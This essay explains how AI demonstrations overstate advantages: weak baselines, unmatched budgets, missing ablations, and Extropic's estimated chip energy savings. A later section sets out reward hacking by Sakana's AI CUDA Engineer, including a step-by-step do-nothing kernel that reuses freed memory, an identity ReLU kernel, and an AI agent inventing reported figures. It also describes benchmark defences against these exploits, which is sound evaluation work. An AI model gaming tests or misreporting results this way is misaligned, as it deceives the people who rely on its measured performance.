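# AI Demonstrations That Do Not Show the Advantage They Claim

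## What a demonstration must show, and how it can fail

An artificial intelligence (AI) demonstration is any result shown as evidence for a claim. It can be a video of a robot, a worked task, a chart, or a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. Companies and university laboratories announce much of their progress through demonstrations, and journalists, investors, forecasters and governments act on them. Most of these announcements imply a comparison, since a new method is news only if it improves on what people already had, but the demonstration itself often contains no comparison.

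Suppose a laboratory announces that its new method solves 90% of a set of problems. This is evidence of an advantage only if it would be surprising were the new method no better than the old one. If the old method also solves 90% of the same problems, the result shows that the new method can solve problems of this kind, but it shows no advantage. If the old method solves only 40%, the 90% is hard to explain unless something in the new set-up is better, though perhaps not the thing the laboratory has in mind. If nobody has run the old method, a reader cannot tell which is the case. Statisticians measure this kind of surprise with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

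### Baselines and budgets

The old method in this example is the baseline, meaning the existing method, system or human performance to which the new one is compared. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a baseline more narrowly, as a reference model (typically a simpler one) that marks the least a new model must achieve to be useful. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the baseline as an experimental control. Like the untreated group in a medical trial, it gives an idea of what would have happened anyway. The textbook warns that a weak baseline makes a mediocre method look strong, and that an unfair one can make a good method look weak. Often researchers adjust the settings of their own method over many trial runs but leave the rival on its defaults.

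Weak baselines are common. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) collected published results from graph machine learning, which learns from networks of linked items. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one score was significantly lower than a score another paper had already reported for the same method. Because one low score is enough for a paper to be counted, this does not mean that two thirds of the claimed advances would disappear against stronger baselines.

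Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, came at the matter from the other side and built the missing competitors. They took 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which had introduced a new deep-learning method, and had a language model write a cheap alternative for each task, with no pretrained components and at most 30 minutes on ordinary processors. Their measure is the share of the published method's gain that the cheap one recovers, counting from a trivial predictor such as "always guess the commonest answer":

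strength = (cheap method − trivial predictor) / (published method − trivial predictor)

If guessing solves 50% of the problems in the invented announcement, a simple method solves 88% and the new method solves 90%, the simple method's strength is 38/40, or 95%. Across the 36 real tasks, the median strength was 95.5%, and on 12 of them the simple method matched or beat the published one. There is some reason for caution, because the language model usually had access to the published score as a target, though not to the test answers. "Simple" is also used loosely, since the model was free to train neural networks and sometimes did. Still, readers have good reason to ask for a simple competitor when a new deep-learning method is presented without one.

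A comparison with a strong baseline still misleads if one side gets more resources. A comparison has a matched budget when both sides get the same money, computing, attempts or time. Suppose the old method has a 50% chance of solving each problem in one attempt. If it gets four independent attempts and a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, its expected score rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. A new method that needed four attempts to reach 90% would then be worse than the old one. The same rule applies when the baseline is human. RE-Bench, one of the tests that *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveys, compares AI systems with expert engineers and gives both equal time.

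Even when two models get the same computing budget, the size of that budget can affect the comparison. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models from several generations on seven benchmarks for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they report allowing far more computing per problem than testers usually do. Scores on several benchmarks kept rising as budgets grew well past the usual limits, and the newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. Giving both models the same small budget can therefore hide most of the difference between them. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over a wide range of matched budgets.

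### Two claims in one announcement

The statement "Our new method solves 90% of these problems" contains two claims. The capability claim is that the system can do something, in this case solve these problems. The attribution claim is that a particular new component or method is responsible for the result. Suppose a laboratory adds a new planning module to an existing language model and credits the module in its press release. The 90% score is direct evidence of the capability but very weak evidence that the module helped, because nobody knows what the language model would have scored alone.

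An ablation supplies that number. The researcher removes or replaces one component, keeps everything else the same, and measures again. In an example from Google's glossary, a model trained on ten features reaches 88% precision, and the researcher drops one feature and retrains. If precision falls to 55%, the feature was probably important, and if precision doesn't change, it probably wasn't. In the invented case, if the system scored 89% without the planning module, the capability claim would still hold, but the attribution claim would lose nearly all its support.

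In June 2025 Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a very small model with a brain-inspired design that pairs a slow planning module with a fast working one. Sapient reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual grid puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the model and published the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The model scored 32% on hidden puzzles, which ARC Prize called impressive for its size. But when ARC Prize replaced the two-module core with an ordinary transformer (the standard design behind language models) of the same size, the results came within about five percentage points, so the hierarchy contributed little to the model's real capability. A loop that feeds the model's answer back for refinement contributed much more. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026)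 cites two further ablation studies in which the separate modules were again not the core factor.

Research on self-improving AI has the same split on a larger scale. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) separates claims about the final system from claims about the process that produced it. Of 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, 26 claimed that the improvement procedure had itself become better. Of those 26, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 isolated the procedure's effect by applying the earlier and later procedures to identical starting systems at a matched budget. Without that comparison, a better final system could just as well come from running the old procedure for longer.

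### False, unsupported, staged, or true and badly tested

Readers who spot a flaw in a demonstration tend to jump to "so it isn't true". That runs together four situations.

The claim may be false, meaning the new method is no better than the old one. To show this, someone has to run a comparison that would have revealed an advantage of the claimed size, and find none. A flaw in the laboratory's test is not enough to show that the claim is false.

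The claim may be unsupported, meaning that the evidence offered does not back it, whether or not it is true. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) gives an example from its own project, whose public materials had at one point credited a forecasting system with beating the market on 70% of roughly two thousand predictions. The figure could not be reproduced, and the records behind it were gone. Two small tests survived, on 15 and 29 events, and in both the system beat the market less than half the time. The paper describes both samples as too small to support a claim in either direction and concludes that the old figure "should be treated as unsupported".

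More often, there is evidence, but the claim goes beyond it. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined the phrase "state of the art" on ten public leaderboards. A higher average score establishes that a model ranks first on average. Readers also take the phrase to mean that the lead is of a meaningful size, that the model wins on most of the tasks, and that dropping a few tasks would not reverse the order. In more than half of the comparisons among top models, at least one of these three implications was false. The models may well be better, but the scores do not show it in the sense that the phrase suggests.

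A demonstration can fail because it is staged or dishonestly reported. For example, an operator may steer a robot from off camera, or a company may film fifty attempts and present the one success as typical. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes a stranger case, in which an AI agent reports a figure that no run produced, because it made the number up or copied it from the paper it was supposed to reproduce. Such a demonstration provides no evidence for the claim. It does not prove the claim false, although most people would reasonably trust the source's other announcements less.

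Finally, a true claim can be poorly tested. A new method may be much better than the old one, but the laboratory may have tested both on problems so easy that each solves 90% of them. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes a breakthrough with gaps in its evidence. The 2012 paper that transformed computer image recognition proposed several techniques at once without ablations, and later work found some of them unnecessary.

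When a claim rests on a poor test, nobody outside the laboratory can tell on the day of the announcement whether it is true. The claim is unsupported either way, and a careful reader has to withhold judgment until somebody runs a better test.

### Why poor tests are ordinary

None of this requires bad faith. Lipton and Steinhardt, who count their own papers among the offenders, suggest several causes, though they say they are speculating. Strong results make authors complacent about explaining them. The field has grown faster than its supply of experienced reviewers, and reviewers reward technical novelty, which encourages authors to present many new parts and discourages them from finding out that one of them produced the whole gain. Press coverage attracts investors, who have sometimes funded a company because of a single paper. Haste and cost also contribute. They concede that the image-recognition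 experiments were so expensive, and the results so significant, that waiting for the ablations was perhaps not worth it.

Convenience also explains many unequal comparisons. Researchers can copy a rival's score from an earlier paper in a minute, while rerunning the rival with proper tuning may take weeks. Sometimes they can't rerun it, because another company owns the system and has released neither the model nor the settings behind its score. A laboratory can then make an honest comparison with the published number without knowing whether the two sides had equal budgets.

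The cost of new experiments does not excuse wording that goes beyond the evidence, though, because Oh's checks use scores that researchers already have. Oh concludes that the obstacle is institutional, because an author who writes modestly gains little while everyone else claims the state of the art, and that conferences would have to change the norm.

### What misjudging the evidence costs

The self-improvement studies show how overrating weak evidence can mislead forecasters. An AI system that gets better at improving AI would speed up everything after it, so a forecaster who took all 26 claims at face value might move a whole timeline earlier, even though only 4 of the studies ran the test that bears on the question. Safety evaluators face a similar risk of false alarms, because a team can spend months guarding against a danger that existing tools posed just as much. *An Approach to Technical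 AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive.

The same document also says that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable where the harm could be severe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this the "evidence dilemma" and give an example. In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If the companies had treated every unsupported claim as false, they would have seen no reason to add the safeguards.

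Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of proof leads regulators to neglect some risks systematically, and they recall how industries used demands for more evidence to delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. Poor tests can add to this neglect. As McFadyen and colleagues point out, a model may fail a task only because it ran out of its allotted compute, and an evaluator who takes the low score as the model's limit will miss what a well-funded attacker could do with it. An unsupported claim of progress should therefore change a forecast little, while an unsupported claim of danger is a reason to run a better test, and sometimes to take precautions before the results are known.

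The checks are mostly simple, and their order matters. The first step is to write the claim as a comparison that names what the new method is supposed to beat. The next is to find out what the developers ran, which results they selected and how they scored them. A reader can then check whether the baseline is strong, whether both sides had matched budgets, and how the score changes without the new part. The starting model should be measured again under the same conditions, with an allowance for chance. The test must also be able to tell two systems apart, which a saturated benchmark cannot do because systems already score near its maximum. If the claim is that AI helps people do something, there should be a control group that worked without it. The last step is to decide how much to change the forecast.

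## Writing the claim as a comparison: the energy-saving AI chip

The first check is to rewrite the announcement as "X beats Y on task Z, by this measure, using these resources", and then to mark each number as measured, simulated or estimated. Measured numbers come from instruments attached to the real device, simulated numbers come from a program that imitates the device, and estimated numbers come from a formula whose inputs may be measured, simulated or assumed. If the announcement leaves out the rival or the task, there is no comparison to judge yet.

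Extropic, a Boston-based start-up, is a good case to practise on because it published both a bold announcement and a detailed paper. Extropic's *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (October 2025) presents a new kind of chip and states that running the company's AI model on such chips "could be 10,000x more energy efficient than modern algorithms running on GPUs". GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that run most AI today. A saving of that size across all of AI would remove electricity as a limit on its growth. In July 2026 Extropic (2026) announced a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million in funding.

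The paper behind the claim is Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*. With its details filled in, the claim reads roughly as follows:

> A future Extropic chip running a new kind of image generator would use less energy per picture than an NVIDIA A100 GPU running a small conventional image generator, when both make tiny black-and-white pictures of clothing at about equal quality. New models would have to be trained for the chip.

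Written as a comparison, the claim is much narrower. It covers one small network instead of "modern algorithms", and the winning chip did not exist when the company made the claim. The need to train a new model matters commercially. Normal Computing, a rival start-up, objects that chips of this type require it, whereas other new hardware could run the models people already have.

### How random bits become pictures

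Ordinary computers spend energy making sure every bit is exactly the 0 or 1 it should be. Extropic's basic circuit, the pbit, uses so little power that the natural electrical noise in its transistors flips the output at random between a high and a low voltage. A control voltage sets how much of the time the output is high, so the circuit works like a coin with an adjustable bias. According to Extropic's *TSU 101* (2025), users give the chip a set of numbers that define a probability distribution, and the chip returns samples from it.

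To get pictures out of coins, the design puts 4,900 of them in a 70 × 70 grid and wires each one to several others, usually 12. Each cell adds up the current values of its neighbours, multiplied by trained weights, and the total sets the bias of its next toss:

P(xᵢ = +1) = σ(2β(Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ + hᵢ))

Here every x is +1 or −1, Jᵢⱼ is the weight between cells i and j, hᵢ is cell i's bias toward +1 or −1, β is an overall scale, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Two cells with a positive weight between them tend to take the same value. The chip randomly redraws the values of half the cells at once, then the other half, and repeats. After enough rounds, the pattern on the grid is a sample from the distribution that the weights define. If the weights come from training on pictures, the likely patterns look like pictures.

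A single grid trained this way tends to get stuck. Almost nothing in the data lies between a shirt and a shoe, so a grid showing a shirt rarely switches to a shoe, and the better the model fits the data, the longer the switch takes. Jelinčič and colleagues avoid this with an idea from diffusion models, the type of AI behind many image generators. In training, they flip the pixels of real pictures at random, a little more at each stage, until only noise is left. They then train a separate grid to undo each stage. To make a new picture, the system starts from random bits and passes them through up to eight grids in turn. Each grid has to make only small changes, so it settles quickly.

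### What Extropic measured, simulated and estimated

The researchers built the random-bit circuit and found that it produced about 10 million random bits a second, using about 0.35 femtojoules for each (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule). Extropic's *Inside X0 and XTR-0* (2025) describes the test chip, X0, which has a handful of such circuits and which the company says is too small to be commercially useful.

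They simulated the grid on GPUs instead of building it, trained the model there and judged its pictures by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a score that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. Lower is better, and the new model scored about 28. Extropic also released the code and paid an independent researcher to replicate the paper. Anyone with a GPU can therefore check the quality of the pictures, but rerunning the simulation cannot show how much electricity a real chip would draw.

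The energy figure comes from a formula:

E = T × K × L² × E_cell

T is the number of denoising stages, K is the number of rounds in each stage, L² is the number of cells in the grid, and E_cell is the energy one cell uses for one toss. With eight stages, 250 rounds, a 70 × 70 grid and 2 femtojoules a toss, this gives

E = 8 × 250 × 4,900 × 2 fJ = 19.6 nanojoules per picture.

An appendix to the paper gives 1.6 nanojoules per stage, or 12.8 nanojoules for eight stages, which is about 1.3 femtojoules per toss. The two results agree well enough for a rough estimate.

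The number of rounds is well founded, because the pictures in the simulations stopped improving after about 250 rounds. The figure for energy per toss is less well supported, because the researchers measured only the energy used to generate the random bit, which is about a sixth of the 2 femtojoules. They used physical models and manufacturing data to calculate the rest, which is the energy for setting the bias, distributing the clock signal and sending each result to the neighbours.

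Jelinčič and colleagues say their model "almost certainly underestimates" the energy a complete device would use. For example, it assumes adjustable resistors, which do not exist as simple components, and it leaves out the circuits that drive signals along wires. In their experience, such estimates come within a factor of ten of a detailed design. A tenfold error would reduce a 10,000-fold advantage to 1,000-fold, which is still very large, so uncertainty about the chip is probably not the biggest weakness in the comparison.

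### The GPU's side

The closest GPU competitor in quality was a small variational autoencoder (VAE), which scored 27.4. A VAE is a network that learns to compress pictures and rebuild them, and can then generate new ones in a single pass. The paper also compares the chip with a generative adversarial network, another single-pass method, and with conventional diffusion models, which need far more energy because they run a network dozens to thousands of times for each picture. Comparing the chip only with diffusion models would have made it look much better still, and the researchers deserve credit for including the low-energy VAE.

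According to the main text, they computed GPU energy by counting the arithmetic operations needed for one picture and dividing by the manufacturer's specified operations per joule. NVIDIA rates the A100 at 19.5 trillion operations a second at 400 watts, or about 20 picojoules (20,000 femtojoules) an operation. The VAE's 40 microjoules therefore correspond to about 2 million operations. That is a fifth of the number of coin tosses on the imagined chip, but each operation uses about 10,000 times as much energy as a toss.

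The rating assumes that the GPU runs at full capacity, which it rarely does with small networks. The researchers measured the same VAE's actual consumption at 150 microjoules, so they are right that the rating underestimates the GPU's energy use.

| Quantity | Value | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One random bit | about 0.35 femtojoules | measured on a test chip |
| Quality of the new model's pictures | FID about 28 | simulated on GPUs |
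| Rounds needed in each stage | 250 | simulated on GPUs |
| One toss by a complete cell | 1.3 to 2 femtojoules | estimated |
| One picture on the new chip | 13 to 20 nanojoules | estimated |
| One picture on the GPU, by rating | 40 microjoules | estimated |
| One picture on the GPU, by meter | 150 microjoules | measured |

The GPU's rated energy is 2,000 to 3,000 times the chip's estimated energy, and its measured energy is 8,000 to 12,000 times the chip's. The paper's central chart shows an advantage of about 10,000, which fits the measured figure better, although the main text describes calculating it from the rating. The ratio also depends on what counts as equal quality. A slightly worse VAE, with a score of 30.5, used 61 microjoules by measurement, less than half as much. The advantage is therefore better described as "thousands" than as "about 10,000".

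### Comparisons that are missing

Jelinčič and colleagues adapted available designs and did not look for the smallest conventional network that makes equally good pictures. They state that their goal was to represent relative scales of energy consumption, not to reach the state of the art. That is reasonable for a first look at a new kind of hardware, but it leaves the baseline untuned.

The arithmetic also uses a lot of energy, because the A100's rating here is for 32-bit numbers. Much AI now runs on shorter numbers, which take far less. In a later calculation, Extropic put the energy use of a newer GPU, the H100, at 0.177 picojoules per operation at its peak rate. (The company labels this figure 32-bit, but it matches NVIDIA's rating for 8-bit numbers.) At 0.177 picojoules each, 2 million operations would use about 0.35 microjoules, and the new chip's advantage would shrink to a factor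 of about 20. This is only a rough bound, because a small network would not reach the peak rate and shorter numbers might make the pictures worse. Still, it suggests that much of the 10,000-fold advantage could come from the choice of GPU arithmetic, and that a small network on an efficient digital chip would be much harder to beat.

The researchers calculate that simulating the new model directly on a GPU would take on the order of 100 microjoules a picture, which they call comparable to the small VAE. If so, the algorithm alone saves no energy, and the entire saving has to come from the hardware, whose energy use is also an estimate.

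Even then, the energy saving may not come from the electrical noise. The proposed chip keeps its data next to the circuits that use it, so signals travel only short distances, and a digital chip could use the same layout. Tohoku University's *New Fully Digital Design Paves the Way for Scalable Probabilistic Computing* (2025) reports a fully digital version of the random-bit circuit, developed with the University of California, Santa Barbara and the chipmaker TSMC. Running the same denoising model on a grid of each kind of circuit would show how much the noise contributes. In UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*, the engineer Kerem Çamsarı says the real question is whether such hardware can beat conventional machines on cost and speed at the tasks it suits. Çamsarı co-founded a competing company, so he has a stake in the answer.

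### From clothing pictures to larger workloads

The benchmark, Fashion-MNIST, consists of pictures of clothes, 28 pixels on each side. The researchers reduced every pixel to black or white, so each picture is 784 bits. This suits the chip, because each of its cells produces one bit. A colour photograph of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels holds about 25 million bits, some 32,000 times as many, and the chip would need some way to represent its colours in bits.

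The saving may not carry over to harder tasks, because they may need more stages, more rounds and more cells, and the energy formula multiplies these together. In the simulations, adding cells helped only if each cell also got more connections, and otherwise it could make the pictures worse. More connections mean more wiring, which raises the energy of each toss. Wider grids also needed more rounds. Jelinčič and colleagues write that it would be naive to expect such a grid to scale up on its own to arbitrarily complex data, since a wiring pattern convenient for a chip designer has no particular reason to match the structure of the data.

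They propose a hybrid instead, in which a small conventional network translates between pictures and bits and the chip does the rest. They tested it in simulation on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The conventional part that generates pictures had 65,000 parameters (trained numbers), while a purely conventional generator of similar quality needed about 500,000. But the simulated chip's part had another 8 million, so the hybrid saves energy only if the chip can run those using very little energy, which again depends on the estimate. The pictures were also of low quality, with an FID of about 60, while the best image generators score below 3. The researchers call it a naive first attempt, but it does show that the approach is not limited to black-and-white pictures.

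Stephen Whitelam, a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory who works on related machines, told Quanta Magazine in *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow* that the designs so far are only as capable as the small digital neural networks of around 1990. He thinks larger circuits and more training should improve on that, but says this "remains to be seen".

### How "could" became "can"

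The paper's abstract carefully says that devices based on the design "could" match GPUs "on a simple image benchmark" with about 10,000 times less energy. The announcement is equally careful when it attributes the figure to simulations on small benchmarks, but it does so well down the page. Near the top, the company says it is unveiling algorithms and hardware that "can run generative AI workloads using radically less energy", and further on it describes the fundamental science as done.

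By summer 2026 the claim had become even less conditional. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) says the company's papers show that a chip like its next one "can achieve several orders of magnitude greater energy efficiency than GPUs". Quanta Magazine's report on the 2025 announcement described a chip that, according to Extropic, can run generative AI with about 10,000 times less energy. It did not mention the simulation or the clothing pictures. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use* was more exact, stating that only the random-bit circuit physically existed.

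Confusingly, Extropic also says one toss of its electronic coin takes 10,000 times less energy than one addition on a conventional chip. The measurements of the circuit are much more directly relevant to that figure, but a toss does not do the same work as an addition. A reader who sees "10,000x" beside a photograph of a working chip could easily take the measurements of the coin as proof of the energy estimate for the picture.

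The paper gives fair support to the narrow claim that a chip of this design might make very simple pictures with much less energy than a small 32-bit network on an A100. It does not support the wider claim that the chip would save nearly as much energy on the AI people use, though a working chip could still show that claim to be true.

Extropic has since designed a larger chip, Z1, with 269,568 random-bit circuits. It has sent the design to be manufactured and plans early access in 2027. As of September 2026, the company's energy figures for Z1 were still theoretical and had risen to an assumed 13 femtojoules a sample. Z1 differs from the design in the paper, with 16 connections per cell and a faster clock, but replacing 2 femtojoules with 13 in the formula gives about 127 nanojoules a picture and reduces the advantage over the measured VAE from thousands of times to about 1,200 times.

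Once a chip exists, the comparison can rest on measurements. OpenAI ran three public models on its Jalapeño chip and found that it drew at most 550 watts, below its 700-watt rating. An equivalent test for Z1 would measure the power a working card draws while it makes pictures of a stated quality, and compare that with a well-tuned digital competitor.

### A small language model on a programmable chip

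Very small models can distort a hardware comparison in both directions. Suppose an engineer runs a language model with 4,000 parameters on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can rewire, and reports a speed of 50,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second. That is fast compared with a commercial chatbot, but each token takes only about 8,000 operations, so the chip is doing 400 million operations a second. A single laptop core can do several billion, so an ordinary program written in C could well run the model faster on the laptop.

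But that defeat would be weak evidence about the FPGA's potential. A model this small fits in the laptop's fastest memory, so the processor rarely waits for data. With a large model it would wait constantly, and avoiding those waits is one of the main reasons to build special hardware. A tiny model also has too few operations to run in parallel, which is how an FPGA makes up for its slower clock.

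Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) has both problems. It presents a small language model divided between Z1 and an FPGA, and claims energy savings of "over 100x" against an H100 GPU. All the energy figures are estimates. The new system would use 0.29 microjoules a token, about 97% of it on the FPGA. The GPU would use 40.9 microjoules a token at 10% of its peak speed, which gives the advertised saving of 139 times. If the GPU ran at peak speed, the saving would be 14 times.

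The GPU baseline also includes unnecessary work. Each output in Extropic's model reads only four inputs, so most of the possible connections are missing, but the GPU calculation includes the energy for multiplying by a zero in place of each missing one. With at least 512 possible inputs, no more than one multiplication in 128 is needed. At the GPU's peak efficiency, the necessary multiplications would use at most 32 nanojoules, compared with 8.7 for Z1's share of the work, and Z1's advantage in those layers would drop from 468 times to less than four. As Extropic points out, though, real GPUs are bad at skipping zeros. A fairer comparison would be with the smallest ordinary model that predicts text equally well, particularly since the company's own experiments suggest that ordinary models achieve more per operation.

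The largest omission, which Extropic makes on both sides of the comparison, is the last step, in which the model scores every token in its vocabulary. If the FPGA does this step, the system's total rises from 0.29 to about 136 microjoules a token. The vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, so by Extropic's method the step would add about 91 microjoules for a GPU running at 10% of its peak speed. That brings the GPU to about 132 microjoules, and the advantage disappears. Extropic suggests that a GPU could do the last step instead, but then the combined system would save only about 30% of the GPU's energy.

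Testing on a small model is unfair to the new chip as well. Scoring the vocabulary accounts for most of the computation in a tiny language model but only a small part in a large one, so a larger model might show much more of whatever energy Z1 can save. Extropic has not trained one yet. Its biggest runs used about a fiftieth of the computation that Extropic projects this design would need to match the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

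## Checking what was run, what was selected and how it was scored

Readers could check Extropic's energy claim on paper because the company had published its formula. Most demonstrations show only an outcome, so the second check is to find out what the system did, how many attempts the one shown was chosen from, how much people or existing software helped, and whether the system could have scored well without doing good work.

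### The AI CUDA Engineer

An AI model running on a GPU relies on kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Most developers use the ready-made kernels in PyTorch, a free software library, but a few specialists write faster ones in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, describes fast kernels as a bottleneck in AI development, so automating the writing of kernels could speed up AI research.

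On 20 February 2025 Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, announced a system called the AI CUDA Engineer. The company claimed that the system's kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster, Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. Clark classified the work as "recursive self improvement" in *Import AI 401*, a newsletter on AI research.

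*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models translated a PyTorch operation into a CUDA kernel and then proposed variants in batches of four. A test program checked each variant for correctness and timed it, and the system used good variants as examples for the next batch. Over the 250 tasks of the KernelBench benchmark, the system produced 30,615 kernels, an average of more than 120 per task, and the test program accepted 17,481 of them as correct. A search like this is as good at finding mistakes in the test program as it is at finding faster kernels, because a kernel that passes the test without doing the work runs fastest.

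Sakana released the kernels, so other people could run them. Within days, users of the social network X had found one that was supposedly much faster than PyTorch and ran about three times slower once they corrected the test. It had passed by reusing memory that held earlier results. In outline, a kernel that does nothing can pass like this:

1. The test program creates some random input and runs the trusted PyTorch version on it. The correct answer now sits in a block of GPU memory.
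2. The test program keeps a copy of the answer for comparison and releases the block. To save time, nothing wipes the released memory.
3. The new kernel requests a block of the same size for its own answer and receives the one just released, with the correct answer still in it.
4. The kernel does little or no work and finishes.
5. The test program compares the block with its copy and finds a perfect match. The timer has recorded only the moment it took to do nothing.

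Suppose PyTorch takes 1 millisecond to run an operation, and the new kernel would take 3 milliseconds to do it properly. If the kernel skips the work and finishes in 0.01 milliseconds, the test shows a 100-fold speedup, even though the kernel would take three times as long as PyTorch if it did the work.

This is reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where developers train a system by rewarding high scores. A system can do this without intending to deceive anyone. NIST, the US standards institute, counts a solution as cheating in an evaluation if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that intent or should have. NIST's reason is that the test no longer measures what people think it does.

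By 24 February Sakana had acknowledged the fault and apologised. In a statement quoted by Halfacree, the company attributed it to "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and said the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana had caught the system reusing PyTorch's results before the announcement and had discarded some early results, but its fix was incomplete.

The statement says that the exploit worked "in a number of cases", and the revised report says "in a small percentage of cases". Even a small percentage could undermine the announced speedups of up to 100 times, because that figure comes from the most extreme results, where a rare scoring error is most likely to appear.

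### What remained of the speedups

The revised report gives a median speedup of 1.52 times on the 186 tasks where the system at least matched PyTorch, and 1.34 times over all 250. These gains are useful if they are real, but they are far below 10 to 100 times. The report still highlights some very large speedups, including one of more than 50 times for multiplying by a diagonal matrix and four between 7 and 85 times for chains of operations.

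In Sakana's own follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) reviewed 200 of the KernelBench tasks and excluded more than 80 as flawed, including the tasks behind all five results. One of those tasks includes a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1. The list in this task has only one entry, so the softmax always gives 1. In the follow-up, a kernel that just wrote 1.0 for the softmax scored a speedup of 124 times.

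In the diagonal matrix example, the kernel performs the whole computation, but the PyTorch version it beats multiplies by a full matrix that is almost all zeros, when it could just scale each row. The speedup is real, but any competent programmer could have gotten most of it by rewriting the PyTorch code.

In the follow-up, which used a new version of the system, the average speedup was 3.13 times on all 200 tasks and 1.49 times without the flawed ones. The exclusions relied partly on judgment, because the team used a language model to identify wasteful PyTorch code. KernelBench's maintainers later kept some unusual tasks that METR had flagged, on the grounds that real software contains them too. Still, it is hard to dispute that the flawed tasks raised the average, and the lower figure fits the estimate Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, gave after the correction. According to Techmeme's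 *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarises a Nikkei Asia article, Ha expected the gain to be closer to 10% to 100%, or 1.1 to 2 times.

Sakana's results therefore support a more modest claim, that the system could write working kernels and some of them were faster than PyTorch. The claimed speedup of 10 to 100 times is unsupported as a general statement, and it is false for the kernel that users on X corrected. METR had published its list of problem tasks six days before the announcement, but Sakana used the benchmark unfiltered to keep its results comparable with earlier ones.

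Other researchers now take precautions with the released kernels. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) started with the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each task. If that kernel gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, the researchers rejected it and moved on to the next fastest.

### Defences against reward hacking

KernelBench's maintainers responded with a new version. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists several common hacks, including the do-nothing kernel, and recommends comparing every result with the physical limit of the hardware. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, arithmetic operations. An NVIDIA H100 can do at most about 990 trillion of them a second at the precision in question, so

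minimum time = 137 billion / 990 trillion per second ≈ 0.138 milliseconds.

If a kernel finishes sooner than the hardware's peak speed allows, it did not do the full multiplication. Anyone can check this from a specification sheet, without seeing the code. But the check catches only the crudest hacks, since a kernel that skips a third of the work may still be slower than the limit.

The lab also made many problems larger. One simple operation had taken 0.013 milliseconds, so little that the fixed time needed to start any kernel hid the difference between a good one and a bad one. It now takes about 7 milliseconds. Testers can also draw inputs from a wider range of distributions. The lab still strongly recommends reading the code behind any high score, because new exploits keep appearing after it patches the old ones.

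A faulty kernel can pass if the test inputs don't vary enough. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested kernels from seven recent models, and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared to be 374 times faster than PyTorch. Its task was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The kernel returned its input unchanged, and it passed because none of the test inputs were negative. Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests, including one with the signs reversed, and made the baseline fairer by switching on a standard speed setting in PyTorch. These changes cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.43 times to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch. The hidden tests affected about 12% of the problems, and most of the fall came from the PyTorch setting.

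Other benchmarks attack the problem from different sides:

- *KernelGenBench* (2026) describes running each kernel normally and then again with its code replaced by an empty function. If the output stays the same, the kernel was not producing it.
- *CANN Bench* (2026) lists fresh inputs, new memory addresses and separate processes among its defences, which would stop a kernel from picking up an old answer.
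- *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts kernels into the software that serves real language models, and measures how quickly and accurately the whole system responds. Work that a kernel postpones or hides then shows up as a delay or a wrong answer.

GSO (General Software Optimization) is a benchmark in which models speed up real software. A model gets credit for a task if its changes pass the correctness tests and achieve at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. Shetty and Jain (2025), who help run the benchmark, added a detector that gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's changes and the model's changes, asks it several times whether the model gamed the task, and takes a majority vote. They tuned the detector by checking hundreds of its verdicts by hand.

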